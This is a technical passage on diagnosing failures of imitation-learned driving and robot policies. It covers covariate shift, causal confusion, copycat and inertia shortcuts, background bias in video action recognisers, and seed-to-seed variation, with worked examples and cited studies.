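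Their training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), aims for a low error rate on the learner's own states. The first network learns from expert recordings as usual. It then drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it encounters. The researchers add these examples to the old ones, train a new network on everything and repeat. In the early rounds the expert can share the driving, because a poor network gets into many situations that a better one never would. The method makes the cost grow in proportion to $T$ when $u$ is small, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate of 0.001, since the new situations may be harder than the expert's. Spencer and colleagues point out that a human expert often can't supply the right actions, because this requires split-second corrections for a car that someone else is driving.

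They also argue that the worst case is often avoidable. If the network can represent the expert's policy, enough data can drive $\varepsilon$ towards zero, and plain behavioural cloning works. They found that the usual benchmarks for imitation learning fell into this easy case. In a middle case, some error remains, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, and no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert. The extra cost is then at most $TCu\varepsilon$. With $C = 10$ and $u = 1$, this bound is 6 for the minute of driving. Without an expert's help, quadratic growth is unavoidable only when some error remains and the learner reaches states the expert never visits.

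Robots that carry out long tasks do worse than their success rate on single skills would suggest. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model that succeeded at 80% of single household skills in simulation. A language model then acted as planner, calling on these skills to carry out tasks with 2 to 15 subtasks. If each subtask had succeeded independently 80% of the time, 41% of the tasks would have succeeded, but only 19% did. Some of the shortfall fits the feedback account, since the robot often stopped in the right place but in a position where its arm couldn't do the next job. However, the shortfall also includes the planner's mistakes, which the single-skill test didn't cover, so it doesn't measure the build-up of errors alone.

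### Why scores on recorded data do not locate the fault

Suppose the car that failed to slow for the pedestrian at dusk had gradually sped up from 50 to 60 km/h over the preceding ten seconds. Its braking distance would then be 44% longer, and the recordings may contain hardly any human driving at that speed on such a street. The network might have responded to the pedestrian if it had stayed at 50 km/h, in which case the fault began before she came into view. An engineer who examines only the frames that show her will see that the network didn't respond and may conclude that its perception failed.

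Open-loop tests are poor at finding such a fault. The network can propose a speed slightly too high in every recorded frame and still score well, because a human kept the recorded car at the right speed, so the errors don't accumulate. Rerunning the network on frames from the failed drive would include the unfamiliar situations, but there are no recorded human actions to compare with its output.

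Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop scores predict driving performance. They trained networks with different architectures, training data and other settings, scored them on recordings and let them drive through a simulated town. The networks' scores correlated only weakly with how well they drove. Some networks with very low prediction error drove very badly, and some with fairly high error drove well.

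One reason is that an average over frames ignores the order of the errors. Imagine two networks that are each off by one degree of steering in every frame. The first errs left and right in turn, so it wobbles around the correct path, while the second always errs left and leaves the road. Their average errors are identical. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried a score that adds up the signed errors over a stretch of frames, multiplied by the speed $v$, before taking the absolute value:

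$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}(a_{i+t} - \hat a_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\right|$$

Here $V$ is the set of recorded frames, $a$ is the expert's steering, $\hat a$ is the network's steering, and $T$ sets the length of the stretch. Over 20 frames at 10 metres per second, the wobbling network scores 0 and the biased one scores 200.

The best alternative scores correlated with driving performance more than 60% better than the usual squared error did. Including images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the side also improved the correlation, probably because they resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake, so the study doesn't cover failures to slow down.

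A good open-loop score doesn't even show that the network used the video. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai and colleagues gave a small network the car's recent motion, such as its past positions and speed, but no camera images. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, its planned paths matched the human driver's about as closely as those of systems with cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li and colleagues found that camera-based systems that also received the car's speed tended to rely mainly on the car's motion. In most of these recordings the car keeps moving much as it was, so its recent motion predicts the next few seconds well.

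Newer benchmarks make this harder to exploit. NAVSIM (2024) leaves out scenes in which holding course is good enough and simulates each plan for four seconds to check for collisions and progress, but the network still plans from recorded frames. Bench2Drive (2024) runs closed-loop tests in a simulator. Closed-loop tests on real roads remain expensive and dangerous, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls it unclear whether the usual tests on recorded driving reflect performance on the road.

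### Finding the moment when a failure begins

Several robot studies from 2026 try to date the start of a failure. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh et al., 2026) defines the failure onset as the earliest moment when a robot departs from every valid way of completing the task and never returns to one. In one recording, the onset is at 13.7 seconds, when a gripper opens too early but the scene still looks normal. The resulting spill becomes visible at 16.4 seconds, and the robot carries on with the task even after that. A failed grasp doesn't count as the onset if the robot succeeds on a later try, so the onset can be identified only once the outcome is known.

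Other definitions place the onset of failure at different times. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) places it at the earliest observable moment when the robot's action causes a deviation that matters to the task. *FailPatch* (2026) asks a vision-language model for the first visible mistake, which should come before the point of no return. If a robot fails to grasp an object, succeeds on the second attempt and then drops it, the *FailPatch* instructions seem to place the onset at the first grasp, while Dong and colleagues' definition places it at the drop. The onset also depends on the policy, since a more capable one might have recovered from the same situation.

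Video alone is a poor guide to exactly when a failure begins. Dong and colleagues gave a vision-language model selected video frames and a description of the gripper's and arm's measured movements. On short episodes, the model placed the onset within half a second of the annotated time in 71% of failures, but in only 31% without the movement data. Without the video, it still found some onsets, but it named the right type of failure in only 15% of cases, down from 73%. On episodes averaging 54 seconds, the full method came within half a second in 40% of failures.

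Alarms that run during operation do not reliably show when a failure began. Dong and colleagues took the first alarm from each of four detectors as its estimate of the onset. Three detectors were trained only on successful runs, and fewer than 2% of their estimates were within half a second of the onset. The fourth was trained on annotated onsets, and 19% of its estimates were that close. Some detectors tended to raise the alarm too early and others too late, but the errors also varied by several seconds between episodes, so a fixed correction could not remove them.

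### Blaming the earliest error that the robot did not correct

Wang and colleagues used a similar idea to assign a cause to each of 81 failed episodes. They excluded an error if the robot completed the affected subtask within its next three attempts or corrected the error later. Of the remaining errors that prevented success, they blamed the earliest. For example, if a robot never manages to pick up a cup, the failed placement that follows counts as a grasping failure. By this method, 21% of the failures began in planning, 26% in navigation and positioning, and 53% in handling objects.

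*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule on a larger scale. Its benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 21 codes for the first unrecoverable error in an episode. Fixed rules assign a code where the simulator's records are clear enough, a language model judges the remaining episodes, and people decide those where its judgement is uncertain. G0.5, a vision-language-action model, failed 8,470 episodes. Of these failures, 28% began with perception or reasoning and 41% with physical execution. Among the episodes that the rules alone could settle, 45% began with perception or reasoning and 32% with physical execution. A misremembered object is easier to detect in the simulator's records than a clumsy movement, so the apparent cause depended partly on the available evidence.

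The codes also assign causes that the robot's behaviour can't establish. In a task where the robot must press a button when it lights up, 90 of G0.5's 190 failures are coded as misreading the light. But G0.5 is a single network, and a wrong press could equally come from reading the light correctly and applying a bad rule, as with the two networks that braked at the same distance. Huang and colleagues say that the coding "is not a causal test".

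Annotators nevertheless agree quite well on such labels. *HELM* (2026) had two people classify the failures of OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model. *RoboGaze* (2026), which studies networks that predict robot video, had each of 914 clips annotated twice. In the table, κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | What the annotators judged | Agreement |
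|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three broad causes | 26 of 30 episodes unanimous, κ = 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues | Detailed causes | 24 of 30 episodes unanimous, κ = 0.79 |
| *HELM* | Failure types in 83 episodes | κ = 0.81 |
| Dong and colleagues | Ten failure categories | 0.94 on average between pairs |
| Dong and colleagues | Time of onset | 50 milliseconds apart on average |
| *RoboGaze* | Whether a clip contains a failure | κ = 0.74 |
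| *RoboGaze* | Time span of a failure | 61% overlap |

*RoboGaze* measures overlap as the time that both annotators marked, divided by the time that either did. The overlap fell from 64% on clips of up to 15 seconds to 50% on clips longer than 80 seconds. Dong and colleagues' six annotators probably agreed much more closely because they saw the gripper and arm data alongside the video and had a written rule for the onset of each type of failure. When a robot is stuck, for example, the rule defines the onset as the moment a time limit runs out. Two people who follow that rule will agree almost exactly, even though whatever caused the robot to get stuck happened earlier.

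An episode may still fail after its earliest error is corrected. Wang and colleagues later added aids for planning, navigation and handling, and reran the same tasks from the same starting points. Of the 17 episodes that had originally failed through planning, nine succeeded, but six failed while the robot was handling an object. The new runs took a different course, so they can't show that the original runs would have reached the same handling errors. But they show that counting only the earliest errors can underestimate how common later weaknesses are, because many episodes end before reaching them.

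## How training data teach the wrong cues

A drive can fail because of something the network learned from its training data. Suppose the invented car's training data include 10,000 frames from streets at dusk, and the human drivers braked in 1,000 of them because something was in their way. In 980 of those 1,000 frames it was a slowing car with its brake lights on, and in the other 20 it was a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. If no other frames show brake lights ahead, a network that brakes only for brake lights gets 99.8% of the frames right, but it keeps driving towards any pedestrian who steps into an empty road at dusk. The brake lights are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it.

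### Why low error does not favour causes

If training minimises squared error, the best possible network outputs the average recorded action $a$ for each input $x$:

$$\pi^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid x]$$

This average depends only on which actions accompany which inputs, so it would be the same whether something in $x$ made the driver brake, resulted from the braking, or just tended to appear at the same time.

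A network that brakes for whatever is in the way would get all 10,000 frames right, so training slightly favours the real reason for braking. But that advantage comes from only 20 frames, and brake lights on a dark street are much easier to detect than a dark coat. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes the same imbalance in robots. A network can come to depend on a background texture because it is easy to learn, even when the object's shape and position predict the right action better.

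Engineers usually check a network on recordings they kept out of training. If they set aside 2,000 of the dusk frames at random, about four will show a pedestrian on an empty road, and the brake-light network will again score about 99.8%. More data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the same point about robot policies that confuse the task with the room or the camera position.

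A shortcut can also cause diagnostic tools to give the wrong explanation for a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often in front of a different background colour. The researchers then tested the robot only in front of white, the colour that had mostly accompanied horizontal pulls. A diagnostic method called Demo-SCORE, which trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book. It could hardly have identified the background as the cause, because the background was white in the successes too. Another method, Cupid, traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in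 front of white. After the researchers used this result to rebalance the training data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of such failures in imitation learning. It describes two imaginary, identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same view with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but on the road B brakes for pedestrians, while A brakes only when the light is on. Because braking is what turns the light on, A has no way to start braking. A drives worse than B despite having more information, which de Haan and colleagues consider the telltale sign of the problem.

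They reproduced the symptom in three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The networks received two consecutive frames as input and learned from recorded expert play. In one version of each game, a small number printed on the screen stood for the previous action. They also added the previous action to the inputs of two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper. The architecture and demonstrations were the same with and without this extra information, and every network reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. Networks trained without the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never did. In Pong, the network trained with the printed number had a lower held-out error but a lower score in the game.

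De Haan and colleagues reproduced results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. Only one of the two versions received the car's past positions. A network has lower perplexity when it gives the recorded actions a higher probability.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
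| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the recordings better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings, but the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap. The table also can't show why adding history made the driving worse. The network may have been copying earlier actions, or its own driving may have produced histories unlike any in the recordings.

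To find out which inputs a policy should use, de Haan and colleagues ran experiments on the policy. They compressed each game frame to 30 or 50 numbers and trained a single network to work with any subset of them switched off:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of numbers, and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which to keep. The researchers let the network play with different subsets and recorded the total score of each game. Because thirty numbers have about a billion subsets, they fitted a linear model to estimate how much each number contributed to the score. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy matched one that had learned from compressed frames without the printed digit. For Pong, they then randomised the numbers that the search had rejected and turned the result back into pictures. The printed digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed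 where they were.

The search works best if each input stands for a separate thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145. The search also requires playing the game repeatedly with parts of the input missing, which would be dangerous with a car on a public road.

### Copying the last action

In many of these cases, the network uses the same shortcut: it copies the expert's previous action, like the network that keeps braking because it has just braked. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong in the recorded drive only when the driver first presses the accelerator, but on the road it would wait forever. They expected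 the problem wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily recover past actions from its input.

They tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as walking and hopping, with networks that saw the last two observations. For both the expert and the trained network, they measured how well a small model could predict the next action from only the previous nine actions. The trained network was more predictable than the expert on every task, and on the humanoid task the prediction error was 38 times smaller for the network. Across tasks, networks that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn lower rewards. Some simulated animals never started to move. This test can be useful for diagnosis because it needs only logs of actions, but predictable actions do not show that a network is copying, since a network that drives more smoothly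 than a human would also be easier to predict.

Wen and colleagues trained the policy to remove from its internal features only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't share. Removing all information about the previous action would discard too much, since the right action is usually to carry on. They trained an opposing network to predict the previous action from the policy's features and the correct current action, and trained the policy to make that prediction difficult.

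Later work has found that copying doesn't explain every failure of this kind. *BPP* (2026) notes that long histories also contain irrelevant patterns over time that a robot policy can learn to rely on. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that follow directions through buildings and fail to change course after a wrong turn. Their visual history contributes to this, but replacing the earlier frames with noise or copies of the current frame left most of the harm in place. If the agents had mainly been reading their earlier movements from those frames, the replacement should have removed most of the harm.

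A driving network can learn to stay stopped even without a history of images. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the CARLA driving simulator on single images and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stopped car almost always stays stopped in the next moment, so a speed of zero predicts that the driver won't accelerate. The trained cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. They couldn't simply remove the speed input, because the network needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

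The study counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours. The best overall results mostly came from training on 10 hours. All the recordings came from one small town, so extra hours mainly added similar driving. The networks also reacted better to other cars whose model and colour were common in the data.

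As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. Although some cars still got stuck, success in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to select the causes of the driver's speed directly. They compressed a view of the scene from above to 128 numbers and kept the two whose past values helped to predict the speed. Inertia failures fell by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. The drop in collisions matters because a model can easily avoid getting stuck by accelerating more, which could cause more collisions. But their selection test, Granger causality,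 only checks whether a variable helps with prediction. It identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that could influence the speed. Otherwise, an effect such as a dashboard light could pass the test.

Some current driving networks still have this weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to designs that give the planner direct access to the car's own motion, which lets the planner bypass the harder work of interpreting the scene. Adding a language model may introduce new shortcuts. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether these systems' better driving scores come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language.

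### Causal confusion or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues trace the misleading correlation to the previous scene and action, $z_t = (s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which affect both the network's current input and the driver's current action. They call $z_t$ a confounder, a common cause that can make two things go together even if neither causes the other. In their view, a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions if it is to keep working when its inputs change.

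Spencer and colleagues reject this diagnosis. They point out that $z_t$ isn't hidden in these experiments, and they apply a standard criterion from the theory of causation. The state $s$ and the action $a$ are unconfounded if

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$$

where $do(s)$ means that an experimenter sets the state instead of merely observing it. If this holds, and if the recordings are unlimited and include every situation, behavioural cloning recovers the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures arise because real recordings are limited or because the network can't represent the expert's policy, and that what follows is the same feedback-driven covariate shift as in their braking example.

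For the dashboard light, the answer depends on whether the light in each frame shows the driver's previous action or the current one. If it shows the previous action, every stop for a pedestrian includes one frame in which the pedestrian is ahead, the light is still off and the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" gets this frame wrong, so a flexible network with enough recordings will learn to respond to the pedestrian. If the light reacts so fast that it shows the current action, the rule is never wrong, however many recordings there are, and a car that follows it never brakes. Drivers would not brake if an experimenter switched the light on by hand, so the two probabilities differ and the failure is causal even by Spencer and colleagues' criterion. In the Atari tests, the printed number showed the previous action, so Spencer and colleagues' argument applies to those tests.

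The two accounts also differ on what such tests should show. If Spencer and colleagues are right, a network that sees the previous action should catch up with one that doesn't, given enough varied data and a suitable architecture. De Haan and colleagues expect it to remain at risk until someone finds the true causes by experiment. In their own tests, some networks caught up when given many more demonstrations, but others didn't within the amounts tested. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with better training and different networks. On the standard version of Hopper, their cloned policy scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and on MountainCar −107.8 against −99.6. They list such scores for seven tasks, none of them an Atari game, so the results don't settle the question for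 images.

Codevilla and colleagues found that inertia failures rose with more data. This does not contradict Spencer and colleagues' argument, which requires data that cover every situation, because 100 hours in one town cannot provide that coverage.

Both sides agree that hidden confounders can make cloning fail even with unlimited data. These are factors that the network can't observe but that affect both the expert's action and the network's input. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out exactly. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During training the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time. The expert can't observe the wind and takes whichever route it is facing.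 The learner can judge which way it is facing only from a compass, which the wind deflects.

In the training data, the compass predicts the expert's choice correctly 60% of the time for one reading and 86% for the other. A learner that always chooses the likeliest action therefore follows the compass. It succeeds 68.8% of the time in training, not far below the expert's 75%. In calm weather it succeeds five times in six, but in wind it takes the exposed route two times out of three and succeeds only a quarter of the time. If the wind later blows three quarters of the time, its success rate is

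$$\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac56 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac14 \approx 0.396$$

A learner without the compass would always take the sheltered route, the expert's more frequent choice, and would still succeed 75% of the time.

Covariate shift through accumulating errors can't explain this failure, since there is only one decision and every combination of goal position, compass reading and action occurs in the training data. Giving some situations more weight can't fix it either, because following the compass has the lowest error for each reading separately, and therefore under any weighting. Noisy sensors can cause a related problem. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that cloning can settle on a systematically biased policy if the recorded states contain measurement errors and conditions later change.

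Removing the misleading input doesn't stop small errors from building up. Tagor and colleagues trained simulated robots by cloning an expert from only the inputs that were safe to use. The robots' success rate was 89% of the expert's in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71% in a larger maze that took about 700, and 31% in a task that took a more complex robot more than 1,000. Correcting for confounding and correcting for covariate shift solve different problems, so a policy may need both.

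An experiment can therefore separate the explanations for a particular failure, though not by editing the suspicious cue alone. If an engineer paints out the brake lights in a recorded frame and the planned speed changes, the network relies on them, but both accounts allow for that. The following changes to training would be more informative:

| Change | If limited data or a limited network is to blame | If a hidden confounder is to blame |
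|---|---|---|
| Train a more flexible network on much more varied recordings | The failure disappears | The failure remains |
| Give more weight to recorded situations that the network reaches when it drives | Driving improves | The bias remains |
| Add the variable that only the expert could observe | Little changes | The failure disappears |

Researchers rarely know what the expert could observe and the network couldn't, so the last change is easiest to make in a simulator.

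In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that Spencer and colleagues "denied" causal confusion, and that under either name it remains a hazard of imitation learning. Their robots combine a large fixed model with a small network that learns corrections when a human operator takes over. The correction is the operator's action minus the fixed model's action, $\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$. Guo and colleagues prove that giving the small network $a_b$, a seemingly natural input, defeats the purpose. The network can cancel $a_b$ exactly by copying it with the sign reversed, so learning the correction becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch.

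In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the fixed model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that couldn't see $a_b$ raised the rate to 95.0%, but adding one that could see it lowered the rate to 40.0%. There were few trials, though the difference is large. Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes the shortcut. Their proof shows that the two learning problems are equivalent for any training set, but learning the operator's whole action would work well with enough data and a sufficiently capable network. Guo and colleagues themselves attribute the poor result to a small network trained on a handful of takeovers, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

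### Action recognisers that read the background

Networks that only classify videos also learn shortcuts, even though their output doesn't affect the next frame. An action recogniser labels what a person in a video is doing. In its training data, people usually ski on snow and play baseball on baseball fields, so the background is often enough to identify the action. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) measured how strongly several kinds of model depend on the background. They used HAT Action Swap, a set of videos that each combine a person from one video with the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. If a model labels that video as playing basketball instead of eating ice cream, it has used the background rather than the person.

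Slow-Only is a conventional video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 match images with text. InternVL3 is a language model that accepts video, tested here in versions with 8 billion and 78 billion weights. Each model chose from five answers, including the person's action and the action associated with the background.

| Model | Named the person's action | Named the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% |
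| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% |

All five models named the action suggested by the background more often than the person's actual action. The larger InternVL3 recognised more of the people's actions than the smaller one but made almost as many background errors. With more frames, InternVL3 recognised more of the people's actions and made fewer background errors. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each video, so they couldn't have used movement.

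The five-answer format makes the models' dependence on the background look more uniform than it is. When CLIP could choose from 400 actions, it named the background's action in 15% of videos and the person's in 4%, so most of its answers matched neither. The background mattered most when it was distinctive. CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos with a weather forecast background, but never answered "dancing ballet" for those with a ballet background. Videos with pasted people also look unnatural, which may have confused the models in other ways. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a second test, Mimetics, in which people mime actions without the usual surroundings. On that test, Slow-Only chose the right action from the full list only 6% of the time.

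An ordinary held-out test would not reveal any of this. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on 50 actions, and it got 49.9% of ordinary test videos right. When they trained and tested it with the backgrounds removed, its accuracy on the ordinary videos fell to 23.5%. However, it also named the background's action on only 2% of the swapped videos, down from 23%. The background is useful evidence because a person on a baseball field is usually playing baseball. It becomes a problem when people appear in places where the training videos rarely showed them, and the same is true of brake lights at dusk.

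Training on people pasted in front of random backgrounds led to a similar trade-off. Slow-Only's background errors fell from 23.4% to 14.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos also fell by about three percentage points. Zhou and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4o mini, a language model, so they changed its instructions. Telling it to consider only the person reduced background errors by about five percentage points, and the best instructions written by another model reduced them by about ten.

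These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. The swapped videos also don't isolate movement, because a still image of a person with a violin can be enough to identify the action. *MoHallBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that accept video, tests more directly whether they infer actions they haven't seen. It measures how strongly a scene $s$ suggests an action $a$ by pointwise mutual information:

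$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, s) = \log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

The value is positive when the action is more common in that scene than elsewhere. In a related test, the model has to identify which action with a given object occurs in the video. The options include the true action, one that usually goes with the object, another that doesn't occur in the video, and "None of these".

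## Separating the effects of architecture, data and random training

A network may learn a shortcut that another network trained on the same recordings does not, because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. To test whether the architecture caused a failure, an engineer therefore has to change only the architecture, retrain the old and new versions with several seeds each, and compare them in closed loop. Testing whether the data caused it requires the same procedure, with only the data changed. Suppose the makers of the example car raise its input resolution, retrain it once, and find that it now slows for the pedestrian at dusk. The higher resolution may be the reason, but the old network might also have slowed after retraining with another seed.

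### Identical training, different drivers

Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks for the CARLA simulator on the same ten hours of driving, changing only the random seed. In dense traffic in a new town, one network hit other vehicles far more often than the other and tended to run into them from behind. The other tended to stop even when there was no danger, and ran out of time more often. An engineer with only the first network would probably look for gaps in the braking examples, while one with only the second would diagnose the inertia problem.

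They also trained the same network twelve times, and divided the variation in the resulting policies into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_I(\pi \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_I[\pi \mid D]\big)$$

Here $I$ stands for the random initial weights and $D$ for the training data as sampled. The first term is the variation that the initial weights cause when the data stay the same. The second is the variation between data samples after averaging over initial weights. Starting from weights pretrained on photographs reduced the spread in success rates from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Codevilla and colleagues call these percentages variances but read them as changes in the success rate, so the numbers are only a rough guide. They also suspect that the order of the training examples matters.

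D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. If $R(f)$ is the expected error of network $f$ on data like the training data, these networks form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R(f) \approx \min_g R(g)\}$$

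When several models fit the data equally well, ordinary testing can't distinguish between them, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one training produces. One example is forecasting an epidemic from its early growth, which depends only on $\beta - 1/d$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $d$ is how many days people stay infectious. The values $\beta = 0.3$, $d = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $d = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

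In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with different random seeds. On ordinary test images the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, more than twenty times as large, but only 0.3 on brightened images. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. Ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

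D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data force on any good network. The compass-following robot in the previous section is an example of a failure forced by the data, because the compass improved its predictions in training. The brake-light network is closer to underspecification, since a network that responds to pedestrians would score at least as well on the same recordings. Retraining with several seeds helps to tell the two apart. If some copies brake for the pedestrian and others don't, both behaviours are compatible with the recordings. If every copy fails, the cause may be the data, but it may also be that this architecture learns the easier cue every time.

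### How much seeds matter in current systems

Driving planners show the same pattern. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that planners trained on the same data with different random seeds had nearly identical open-loop losses but drove substantially differently in closed loop. The planners had different weaknesses, so alternating between two of them while driving worked better than using one.

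On a real robot arm, models that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, trained with four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket. The four versions started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten test runs, but their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. Those demonstrations could not reveal a failure to start, because the human operator always moved.

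Other systems are more stable. *WorldToken* (2026) compares 25 pairs of robot policies that differ in their seed. The success rates in one pair differed by 25% of their average, but the median difference was under 2%, which is within the variation from repeating the same test. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), three seeds gave the same ranking of four image encoders, although the success rate with one encoder ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%. Three training runs of the driving model in *CLOVER* (2026) scored within 0.02 points of each other on NAVSIM. But models tested on NAVSIM plan from recorded frames, and the differences between the planners that Li and colleagues studied appeared only when the planners drove.

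Even a single trained network can score differently from one test to the next. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that outcomes in CARLA vary even when the traffic seed is fixed. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a companion study on the same arm, two tests of the same network differed by 2 successes in 10 on average.

Suppose an engineer trains versions A and B with $k$ seeds each, and the scores vary between seeds with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

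$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{k}}$$

If two versions of a system are each trained with three seeds, and each version's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across seeds, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 6.5 points, so a gain of five points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 32 seeds for each version.

Testing the same networks more times doesn't replace training more networks. Two of Cowling's networks, trained with a running average of their weights, started in 12 of 20 runs, while two trained without it started in only 2 of 20. If every run had the same chance of starting, a standard test puts the odds of such a difference at about 1 in 500. But that test doesn't account for variation between trained networks, and with only two networks of each kind, Cowling declined to attribute the difference to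 the averaging.

The effect of a training recipe can also be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Cowling first adapted another model, π0.5, by training small added components that amounted to 0.07% of its weights, and it succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. When he trained the whole part that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200. With Diffusion Policy, a third type of network, the robot hardly ever started moving. In the training demonstrations, the operator had waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Cutting out these pauses and retraining raised the success rate from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, so most of the problem had been in the data.

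### When two changes work only together

Suppose the makers of the invented car collect more recordings at dusk and also build a network with a higher input resolution. They train all four combinations and count failures in 100 test scenes:

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 20 | 17 |
| New data | 18 | 4 |

The new data alone prevent 2 failures and the new network alone prevents 3, but together they prevent 16. Preventing the other 11 takes both changes. This could be because the old network shrank distant pedestrians to a few pixels, so more examples of them helped little, while the new network could resolve them but had too few examples to learn from in the old data.

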